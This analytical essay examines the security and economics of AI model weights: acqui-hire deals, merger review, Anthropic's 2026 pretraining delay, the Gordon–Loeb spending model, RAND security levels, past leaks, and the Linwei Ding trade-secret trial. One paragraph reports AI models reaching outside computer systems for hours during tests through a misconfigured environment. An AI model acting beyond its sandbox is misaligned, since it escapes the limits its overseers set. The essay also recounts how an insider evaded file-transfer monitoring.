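Alphabet's accounts are the best available indication that the weights contributed little to the price of the Character.AI deal. Alphabet recorded the deal as the acquisition of a business, with $2.7 billion of goodwill and $413 million of intangible assets. The intangible assets, which presumably include the licence, are about 13% of the total. Goodwill includes the hired team, so most of the money apparently went on people and on benefits that Alphabet could not assign to any particular asset.

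The 13% may be too low. A listed American company must write down a licence year by year, which reduces its reported profit, but it writes down goodwill only if the goodwill loses value. Buyers therefore have a reason to assign as much of the price as possible to goodwill. Google's licence was also non-exclusive, and exclusive rights might have cost more.

No later deal on record gives a clearer price for a language model. The closest is Nvidia's December 2025 deal with Groq, a start-up that designs AI chips. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence and hired some of the staff for $17 billion, of which it owed $4 billion within a year. Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion of goodwill and $2.5 billion of "developed technology", with the technology making up about 15% of the total. Chip designs may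 well stay useful for longer than weights, but the split is close to Alphabet's.

There is no published breakdown of the $2.4 billion Windsurf deal. Alphabet (2025) reported $1.3 billion of new goodwill from all of its deals in the first nine months of that year, so goodwill can account for at most about half of the price. EMARKETER's *Google and Cognition divvy up Windsurf to boost AI coding* says the price included several years of pay for the people Google hired. A company normally records pay as an expense while the employees earn it, which could explain part of the amount not recorded as goodwill.

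Inflection's licence fee is especially hard to read as the price of a model. Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models, which were better, and The Decoder said the fee seemed excessive for models that could not compete with OpenAI's. Microsoft told the CMA that it needed the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. If so, much of the $620 million paid for protection from lawsuits. How a payment is labelled may also be somewhat arbitrary when two companies agree on a licence, a waiver and a mass hiring within days.

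Hu and Varghese reported in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* that Inflection used the fee to pay Greylock, Dragoneer and other backers. According to McKay's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*, early investors would receive 1.5 times their money, those in a later round of $1.3 billion would receive 1.1 times, and all would keep their shares. Paying the whole later round 1.1 times its money would take $1.43 billion, more than twice what Microsoft paid, so either Inflection added unspent cash of its own or some investors took less. The promised returns depended on how much investors had put in, which has little to do with what the models could earn.

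The time saved by such a deal is harder to price. The CMA concluded that Microsoft gained a team that had shared know-how and established projects and could start on Microsoft's products at once. Hiring the same people one by one would have taken months longer, and buying the start-up outright might have taken longer still if the buyer had to wait for regulators. McKay quotes the investor Venky Ganesan, who expected large technology companies to use such deals to get technology and staff without approval from the US Federal Trade Commission.

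The CMA also found that intellectual property in this field is unlikely to keep its competitive value unless a skilled team continues to develop it. Weights and staff are thus worth more together than apart, and accounting can't fully separate their values. Without a team, the weights soon lose their commercial value to a company that wants to compete at the frontier, but someone who wants to use the model for fraud or cyberattacks doesn't need the team. The low price of the weights in these deals is therefore a poor measure of the harm a leak could do.

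### Who guards the copies

Licensing a model usually means that one more company holds a copy of its weights. Microsoft needed a working copy of Inflection's models to offer them on its cloud service. Inflection kept its own copy and announced plans to license Inflection 2.5, its latest model, to other companies. Google's licence covers Character.AI's language model technology, which presumably includes weights, though the contract is not public. Google also got rights to some of Windsurf's technology, and Cognition bought the rest of the company. Each company that receives the weights has its own staff, servers and backups, and a thief can steal the weights by breaching any one of these companies.

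The new holder may keep the weights safer, since Microsoft and Google have large security teams and much to lose from a theft. The start-up may have trouble guarding what it keeps. Almost all of Inflection's staff left, and the CMA notes that the company needed help from former employees who had moved to Microsoft to support their replacements. The people who build a training system often know best where its copies are and who can reach them. If they leave together, nobody who remains may remember an old backup on a rented server. Character.AI kept most of its staff, so it was better placed to protect its old weights, but it had less commercial reason to do so once it had moved to open models.

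There is no public evidence that either company lost its weights, and by 2026 their models were no longer especially powerful. The problem would be more serious if a start-up with a dangerous model made the same kind of deal. A leak by the start-up could also end the buyer's trade secret protection, so the buyer would have a reason to write security standards, inspections and the deletion of disused copies into the licence. But a buyer that mainly wants the staff, and expects to replace the model within a year, has little reason to pay for such terms.

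### Whether the deals counted as mergers

Competition authorities had to decide whether a company that hires people and takes a licence has acquired a business. British merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise means all or part of the activities of a business. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only separate ingredients of a business, because the employees had resigned individually, no minimum number had to accept its offers, and Inflection still owned Pi and all of its technology.

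The CMA disagreed. It looked at the substance of the deal and asked whether part of Inflection's business had continued inside Microsoft. Microsoft had nearly the whole team, its know-how and access to the technology, and the team went on developing AI products for consumers. The CMA thought the team and its know-how would have been enough even without the licence. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had not previously considered a hiring deal of this kind in practice.

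The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal in September 2024, because Inflection was a weak competitor. Pi had a very small share of British chatbot visits, and rivals could easily copy its emphasis on emotional intelligence. Potential business customers saw no advantage in Inflection's models over those of established suppliers. These findings make it hard to believe that the models alone were worth $620 million.

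Other European authorities reached a similar view of the law but could not act. The European Commission regarded the deal as a merger but dropped the matter after a court ruling limited member states' requests for review and seven states withdrew theirs. Germany's competition authority also saw a merger but found that it could not intervene because Inflection did too little business in Germany. In the United States, news outlets reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining Google's deal with Character.AI. In March 2026, US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia that its Groq deal appeared "structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators".

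Merger review would make such deals more visible. The CMA obtained internal documents that the public would otherwise never have known about, though it redacted much of their contents. But it was looking for harm to competition, so it had no reason to ask how many copies of Inflection's weights existed or who would protect them. A deal between two companies that are careless with weights could easily pass the same review.

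### Google's responsibility for Character.AI

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he died by suicide in February of that year, after long conversations with a chatbot on the app. Garcia argued that the app was defective and that Google shared responsibility for it.

In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead, including those against Google. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not find Google responsible. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* explains the two arguments against Google that the judge accepted. One treats Google as a component maker, like a firm that supplies a faulty car part. Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model and had helped to integrate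 its models into the app.

The other argument is that Google aided Character.AI's wrongdoing. Google had decided in 2021 not to launch the founders' earlier chatbot, and its employees had allegedly warned that users might read too much into a model's words. The judge thought this could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. She also relied on Google's supply of cloud computing, which she described as tailored to Character.AI's needs. Goldman objects that Google might later have shown that the founders had fixed the problems it knew about in 2021.

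None of this depended on the $2.7 billion deal, which Google signed about six months after Setzer's death. Garcia needed evidence of what Google had done earlier. A plaintiff would have a much weaker case if her only complaint was that a large company had later licensed the model and hired its makers. Under American law, a company that merges with another generally takes on its liabilities, but a buyer of assets alone generally does not. Courts make exceptions, for instance if the sale was really a merger or the parties meant to escape creditors. A licensee that takes no shares and leaves the start-up in business is even further from a merger, even if it has hired everyone who understood the model.

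That could leave injured people with a claim against a company that has little money. If a start-up passes its licence fee on to investors, less remains to pay damages, although creditors can sometimes recover the money if paying it out left the company insolvent. The buyer may thus count as having acquired a business under merger control law without becoming liable for that business's debts and lawsuits.

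Goldman warns of the opposite danger. He reads the ruling as suggesting that any developer that supplies a model for someone else's product could be strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for resulting harm. Developers might then refuse to let others build on their models, which he considers a serious drawback because it would concentrate the industry further. It would also leave fewer companies with copies of capable models, which is an advantage if the main concern is proliferation.

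The courts did not decide the matter, because in January 2026 the defendants agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The agreement included Google and both founders, so the founders' move to Google had not taken them out of the litigation. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) lists cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

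The settlement spared the families a trial and Google a verdict on whether it was responsible for a model it had helped create. According to the blog AI Laws, the two sides had already begun to exchange evidence, but because the case settled before trial, much of it may never become public. Other judges can consider the May 2025 ruling but do not have to follow it.

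## Anthropic's 2026 training delays and how much security an owner will buy

In autumn 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a new model so it could first make the weights harder to steal. A delay loses a developer time and revenue, so the decision gives some indication of how much an owner will give up to protect its weights. In a simple economic model, owners buy a good deal of security, but less than the public would want if theft could also harm other people.

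### One delay or two

Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that the company did not name the model, give dates or say whether the launch date had changed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds that Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue.

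In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued on 30 November that developers should slow down enough to build AI safely. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the essay's passage on a delay, in which Amodei wrote that the next generation of models required better security and better alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and human intentions) than Anthropic had at the time. The company had therefore moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

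The two accounts probably describe the same delay. Six weeks is more than a month, and both accounts concern the pretraining of a new frontier model and give the protection of weights as a reason. Before it filed the prospectus on 26 October, Anthropic could have decided to postpone a run due in November. However, press reports of the prospectus describe a delay that had already happened and mention only theft as a reason, while Amodei also cited alignment. The prospectus gives no date or model name, so it could refer to an earlier, separate delay.

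Postponing the training makes sense as a security measure, because weights become worth stealing well before a model goes on sale. A developer saves copies of the weights throughout a training run, and the later copies have much of the finished model's ability. If someone steals one, improving security afterwards doesn't undo the theft.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also shifted dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Presumably only some of them will work on protecting weights.

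In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei on two further delays with other purposes. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and limited its staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring.

The six-week delay may set Anthropic back less than it appears to. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, cites a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. Outsiders cannot check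 this, although the independent evaluators who now have employee-like access to Anthropic might be able to.

Still, the delay was more than Mowshowitz expected in October, when he concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Why the rise in the share price proves little

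Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan, and ended the day up 15.9% at $106.45, according to ABC News. The evidence that investors reward a company for guarding its weights is very weak.

To measure how news affects a share, economists subtract the movement of the whole market and compare the remainder with the share's usual daily changes. The market explains only a little of the rise that day, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45%. But a 7% rise was ordinary for this share, which was in only its seventh day of trading and had been erratic. On the first day it opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). On the second it hovered around $86, according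 to Nolan's *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (2026). It gained about 11% on the Friday before the essay appeared.

Investors had other news to consider. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, though Nolan reports that the company had not confirmed this. The essay also proposed new laws, which some investors may have expected to burden competitors more than Anthropic. If the delay was the one already in the prospectus, part of the news was a month old.

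The size of the rise in the share price is another reason for doubt. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, so a rise of $14.57 a share added roughly $260 billion. A six-week delay could hardly have gained or lost shareholders that much, and any reaction to it would be very hard to detect among movements of this size.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, published what became the standard economic model of security spending in 2002. An owner chooses an amount *z* to maximise

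(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*

Here *v* is the chance of a theft if the owner spends nothing, *S* is the chance that remains after the owner spends *z*, and *L* is what a theft would cost. The first part of the expression is the expected loss that the spending prevents. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security reduces the risk by less than the one before. The owner should stop when another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss.

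They showed that for two broad families of *S*, the best *z* never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*. An owner with a 20% chance of losing $10 billion has an expected loss of $2 billion and should spend at most about $736 million to reduce it.

Suppose that

*S* = *v* ÷ (1 + *z* ÷ $100 million)

and that *v* is 20%. The first $100 million halves the risk to 10%, and the second lowers it only to 6.7%. The best amount is then

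*z* = √($100 million × *vL*) − $100 million

For the owner who would lose $10 billion, this comes to about $347 million, which leaves a risk of 4.5%. If society as a whole, including the owner, would lose $100 billion, the right amount is about $1.3 billion, which leaves a risk of 1.4%.

| | No spending | Best for the owner | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $0 | $347 million | $1,314 million |
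| Remaining risk | 20% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Spending plus owner's expected loss | $2.0 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Spending plus society's expected loss | $20.0 billion | $4.8 billion | $2.7 billion |

In this example, self-interest leads the owner to prevent most of the harm. With no law requiring it, the owner spends enough on security to lower the total cost to society from $20 billion to $4.8 billion. Society would gain a further $2.1 billion if the owner spent enough more, but the owner would be about $660 million worse off.

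The cost of a delay belongs in *z* along with the cost of guards and software. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would have postponed nearly $800 million in revenue, though the actual cost would be lower because postponed revenue isn't lost profit. That sum is more than twice what the owner in the example would spend on security, but Anthropic might lose far more from a theft than the example's $10 billion. If the loss were $50 billion, the owner would spend $900 million by the same formula. The delay could therefore have served the shareholders' interests, so it doesn't show that Anthropic put the public ahead of them.

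No one knows the real values of *v*, *S* and *L* for frontier weights, so the model is more useful for seeing what drives the decision than for setting a budget. It also treats *v* as fixed. But thieves will try harder to steal more valuable weights, so a developer whose weights become widely known to be worth billions of dollars may face a higher risk with the same defences.

The 37% limit can also fail. Later researchers, including Kjell Hausken in 2006, studied cases in which security spending achieves almost nothing until it is large. For example, a programme might cost $1.5 billion, lower the risk from 20% to 2%, and be useless if half-finished. It would save the owner $1.8 billion in expected losses, so the owner should buy it, even though it costs 75% of *vL*. If the price were $5 billion, the owner would refuse, even if the programme would save society $18 billion. Protection against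 a determined government may well be like this, because it could require new buildings and specially designed hardware. The gap between what owners buy and what society needs would then be much larger than in the table.

### Losses that fall on other people

An owner whose weights are stolen may lose customers to a cheaper copy and have trouble winning new contracts, but it does not bear the losses of a hospital that criminals attack with the stolen model. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so harm beyond that point gives them no further financial reason to pay for security.

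The owner's loss can also be larger than society's. If a competitor steals a harmless chatbot and sells access at half the price, the owner loses revenue but customers save money. Because much of the owner's loss is someone else's gain, the owner may spend more on secrecy than society would want. The incentive to guard weights depends on how profitable a model is, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is.

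Legal liability could narrow the gap by making owners pay for harm to others. Amodei argues that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). American courts have sometimes judged reasonable care by Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, which is close to Gordon and Loeb's formula. Under this test, a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. A court that counted the harm to everyone could expect the owner in the example to spend about $1.3 billion on security.

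In practice, victims would have trouble winning lawsuits. They would have to show that a criminal had used stolen weights, and that the theft succeeded because the owner was careless. The owner would blame the criminal. A small developer might also have too little money to pay damages, in which case the threat of a lawsuit would give it little extra incentive to protect its weights. Amodei thinks regulation is needed as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees because "the incentives do not line up" under liability alone.

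Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some freedom to spend more on security than shareholders would choose. It told investors that it must balance their financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, not people harmed by a stolen model.

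Governments could also pay for some of the security themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, recommends public investment in measures that individual companies "cannot justify commercially". In the example, this corresponds to the gap between $347 million and $1.3 billion. The experts' top priority was a national strategy to deter governments from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights was also in their top ten.

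Some of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers and could profit from the recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND, the research organisation that employs several other contributors, arranged an independent review. The rankings show what informed people consider urgent, but they don't measure the amount of security that AI developers now fail to buy.

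### Guarding a model after it stops earning

The owner's loss *L* falls as a model ages. In the earlier valuation example, the model with a two-year life kept only about a fifth of its value after one year. If *L* fell in the same way, from $10 billion to $2 billion, the formula would give a budget of $100 million and a remaining risk of 10%. Once *L* reached $500 million, the owner's budget would be zero and the risk would return to 20%. If a theft could still cause $100 billion of harm, the right budget for society would remain $1.3 billion throughout.

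Whether the harm stays that high depends on what else a criminal could use. A stolen model adds little danger once anyone can download an equally capable one, and the best open-weight models have recently trailed the leaders by a few months on average, though that average may hide longer gaps in particular dangerous skills. An owner's interest in protecting a model can also fade within months, since Anthropic released new models in September, October and November 2026. The worrying period lasts from when the owner has a better model to sell until equally dangerous models are freely available.

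The mismatch between a model's value to its owner and the harm from its theft could be greatest for a model that a company decides is too dangerous to sell. Such a model may earn nothing directly, although the company can still use it for research, and its theft could do more harm than the theft of any model on the market.

Owners have some reasons to keep guarding old weights. A company that stores old and new models in the same system protects both when it secures the newest one, and the theft of even an obsolete model would embarrass it. It could also delete old weights, which removes the risk of theft if no copies survive. Anthropic, however, committed in November 2025 to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. It will therefore have weights to protect long after they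 have lost their commercial value.

### RAND's five security levels

Calling security "good" means little without specifying the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, defined five security levels by the kind of operation each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Resources of such attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
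| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and company insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The attackers' budgets in the table look plausible given the cost of a frontier model, since a government might consider $1 billion a reasonable price for the results of several billion dollars of research.

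Developers have generally promised less than level 5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a standard meant to protect weights from most criminal groups, corporate spies and less sophisticated insiders. This standard is close to level 3, although it excludes sophisticated insiders and highly targeted government attacks. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, partly because it considered the highest levels of security unrealistic for one company.

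Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale to recommend level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. Google added that one company's security has much less social value if others don't adopt similar measures. A thief who fails at one developer may be able to steal an equally capable model from another. OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed security controls for its more dangerous models but did not match them to RAND's levels.

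AI progress has made these commitments more demanding. ABC News reports that the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI. A model that did the same for Google might well require level 3 under Google's framework, and level 4 could follow soon.

Amodei's essay is the most useful recent evidence on Anthropic because he acknowledged that the company's existing security was not good enough for its next model. But when he announced the delay, he did not specify which attackers the new security standard should stop, so outsiders cannot compare the standard with RAND's levels or judge in January whether Anthropic has met it.

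The law does not yet set a common minimum for protecting weights. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such risk management remains voluntary. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but it does not set a minimum level of protection. A company could comply with that part of the law by publishing a weak standard and following it.

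### Whether anyone has stolen weights

People have taken or leaked weights several times, though the confirmed cases did not involve the most capable models of their day. In October 2022 intruders took image models from NovelAI, a start-up, and the files spread online. Llama leaked in 2023 after Meta shared it with approved researchers, and the leak led to the takedown notices described earlier. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that someone at an early customer had leaked a version of one of its models. The last two leaks came through organisations the developer had trusted with a copy, so strong security at the developer itself would not have been enough to prevent them. The Linwei Ding prosecution concerned AI secrets other than weights.

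Intruders have also entered leading developers' business systems without reaching weights. In 2023 someone read messages on an internal OpenAI forum, but the company believed the systems holding its models were untouched. OpenAI told its employees that April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, when *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets* (Metz, 2024) was published. According to Metz, executives did not tell the public because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners and they believed he had no ties to a foreign government. An intrusion into Anthropic's business systems in October 2026 did not reach weights either.

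The OpenAI intrusion shows that parts of a frontier developer were easier to break into than customers might have expected. It provides little evidence about how secure the weights were, because a sensible company guards them much more closely than a staff forum.

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure in its prospectus. Radar Digital reports that four of its models reached outside computer systems during security tests because a misconfigured test environment was still connected to the internet. The unauthorised sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were trying to escape human oversight, and nothing indicates that any weights left the company. But the length of the sessions suggests that its monitoring was slow to detect unexpected connections, which would also matter during a theft of weights.

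No leading developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a victim may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it. Suppose there was a 20% chance that someone had stolen a particular model, and that a theft would become public one time in four. After hearing nothing, an outsider should estimate the chance of a theft at

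(0.20 × 0.75) ÷ (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 16%

If three thefts in four became public, the same silence would lower the estimate to about 6%.

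## The Linwei Ding trial and what the law does about stolen AI secrets

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August and let the theft convictions stand. Ding took no model weights, but a developer whose weights were stolen would rely on the same laws, so the case is a fair guide to what they can do.

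### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helped chips work efficiently in its AI data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied confidential files for almost a year, starting in May 2022. He pasted material from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), 105 of them contained the alleged trade secrets.

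The seven categories of secrets in the indictment cover Google's own AI chips, the machines that house these and other chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card. None includes model weights. The documents might have helped Ding build a supercomputer for training models, but they would not have let him run Gemini, Google's main model. His copying method also suited text and diagrams, not a file of several hundred gigabytes, so the case provides little evidence of whether Google would notice someone copying its weights.

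Within a month of the first uploads, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. In one document, Zhisuan wrote of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China that December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge in California to make it look as if he was at the office.

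Google noticed some new uploads that month. Ding signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, but did not mention the files he had copied earlier. Google found those files only after it learned that he had presented to investors as Zhisuan's chief executive. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

### What prosecutors had to prove

Both offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. For either one, prosecutors must prove that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received it without permission. The other requirements differ.

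| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Intended benefit | Economic benefit to anyone except the owner | Any benefit to a foreign government, or to a body or agent acting for one; knowing of the benefit is enough |
| Harm to the owner | The defendant intended it or knew of it | Not required |
| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Not required |
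| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine per count | $250,000 | $5 million |

Prosecutors charged Ding with each offence seven times, once for every category of secret. His lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets. They said Google had described much of the technology in public patents and had marked even a cartoon as confidential. They compared each document to one piece of a puzzle, worth little without the billions of dollars Google had spent on its data centres. The jury rejected these arguments and convicted Ding on all 14 counts after three hours, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported.

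Judge Vince Chhabria agreed with the jury about the theft. In June, he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

The espionage charges failed mainly because of timing. Prosecutors had to show that when Ding committed the theft, he intended or knew that it would benefit a foreign government, though Chhabria had ruled before the trial that they did not need to show that one had sponsored it. The charges covered uploads that ended in April 2023, but most of the evidence about the Chinese government dated from that autumn. In November Ding circulated a presentation that cited China's national AI policies. In December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, and a Zhisuan memo discussed selling services to state agencies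 and universities.

Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned to work with the Chinese government from the start. They also argued that his download of the files to his own computer in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that the theft was complete by April and that prosecutors had never asked the jury to treat the December download as a theft.

The judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage on 20 August. In a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nothing at trial showed that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the Chinese government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. At most, Ding had "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023. The charges might therefore have failed even with better timing, since the judge seems to have doubted that hoping to sell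 services to a government amounts to stealing for its benefit.

The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his theft conviction.

### How the value of a secret affects the sentence

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000.

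U.S. federal judges start from sentencing guidelines but may depart from them. For theft, the guidelines assign a base level of 6 and add levels according to the victim's loss. The table shows the effect for a first offender under the guidelines in force at Ding's sentencing, before any other adjustment.

| Loss | Levels added | Total level | Suggested prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 0 to 6 months |
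| $200,000 | 10 | 16 | 21 to 27 months |
| $10 million | 20 | 26 | 63 to 78 months |
| $300 million | 28 | 34 | 151 to 188 months |

Loss means the actual loss or the loss the thief intended, whichever is greater. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. They put his sentencing range at zero to six months, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), arguing that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors could not show he meant to harm it financially. They cited Judge Chhabria's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product. The judge had also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

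Other thieves have received longer sentences. Anthony Levandowski got 18 months for taking self-driving car secrets from Google, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. The department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* reports that Chenguang Gong got 46 months for stealing technology for detecting missile launches.

The dispute over loss would be much larger for weights. A developer's actual loss may be close to zero if the thief never sells access to the copied model. But the guidelines also let a judge estimate the loss from the cost of developing the secret, which for a frontier model could put the theft in the highest bracket of the loss table. Appeals courts have limited this method. In 2016, one overturned a three-year sentence for Yihao Pu, who had copied trading firms' software. The trial judge had used the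 roughly $12 million development cost as the loss, without evidence that Pu intended to cause a loss of that size.

American courts disagree about a similar question in civil cases, which is whether an owner can recover the research costs a thief avoided. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an owner can recover its own losses plus any further gain to the thief, and a court can triple the total if the theft was wilful and malicious. In *Epic Systems v. Tata* (2020), an appeals court allowed $140 million for avoided research costs. Three years later, in *Syntel v. TriZetto*, another appeals court struck out $285 million of avoided costs because the owner still had its secrets, they had kept their value, and an injunction had stopped the defendant from using them. A developer that sued over the $225 million training run in the earlier example might therefore recover the full cost in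 one court and very little in another.

Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that companies are bringing more trade secret suits, partly because other legal protection for AI technology is limited.

None of these methods includes the danger to the public. A judge can consider that danger when deciding how serious a crime was, but the starting point for the sentence depends largely on how much money the owner lost or the thief hoped to gain. Someone who steals a model that is good at designing weapons but has no commercial value could therefore start near the low end of the table.

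### How careful an owner has to be

A defendant can argue that the owner failed to take reasonable measures to protect its secrets, so the indictment describes Google's security at length. Google had guards, cameras and badge readers at its buildings. It checked the identity of each device on its network, required two-factor authentication and logged file transfers. Its systems alerted the security team if someone appeared to log in from one place while their badge opened a door in another. Only employees whose work required the secret documents could open them, and every employee had signed a confidentiality agreement.

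Ding got around these measures for a year with a notes app and later with a colleague's help. Google still kept its legal protection, because courts have never required an owner to stop every thief. In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over an unfinished chemical plant to record its design, and an appeals court held that DuPont did not have to build a temporary roof over the site. In *Rockwell v. DEV* (1991), Judge Richard Posner explained that precautions cost money and slow down work, so a court should weigh those drawbacks against the benefits.

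Posner's comparison counts only the benefits to the owner. Courts also tend to look at what similar companies do. If most developers protect their weights against criminals but not against the best foreign intelligence agencies, a developer that does the same would very probably pass. The test does push companies to take some useful basic steps, such as keeping a list of who can open a file. But it hardly requires more security than a sensible owner would buy in its own interest, so it does almost nothing to close the gap between private and public interest described earlier.

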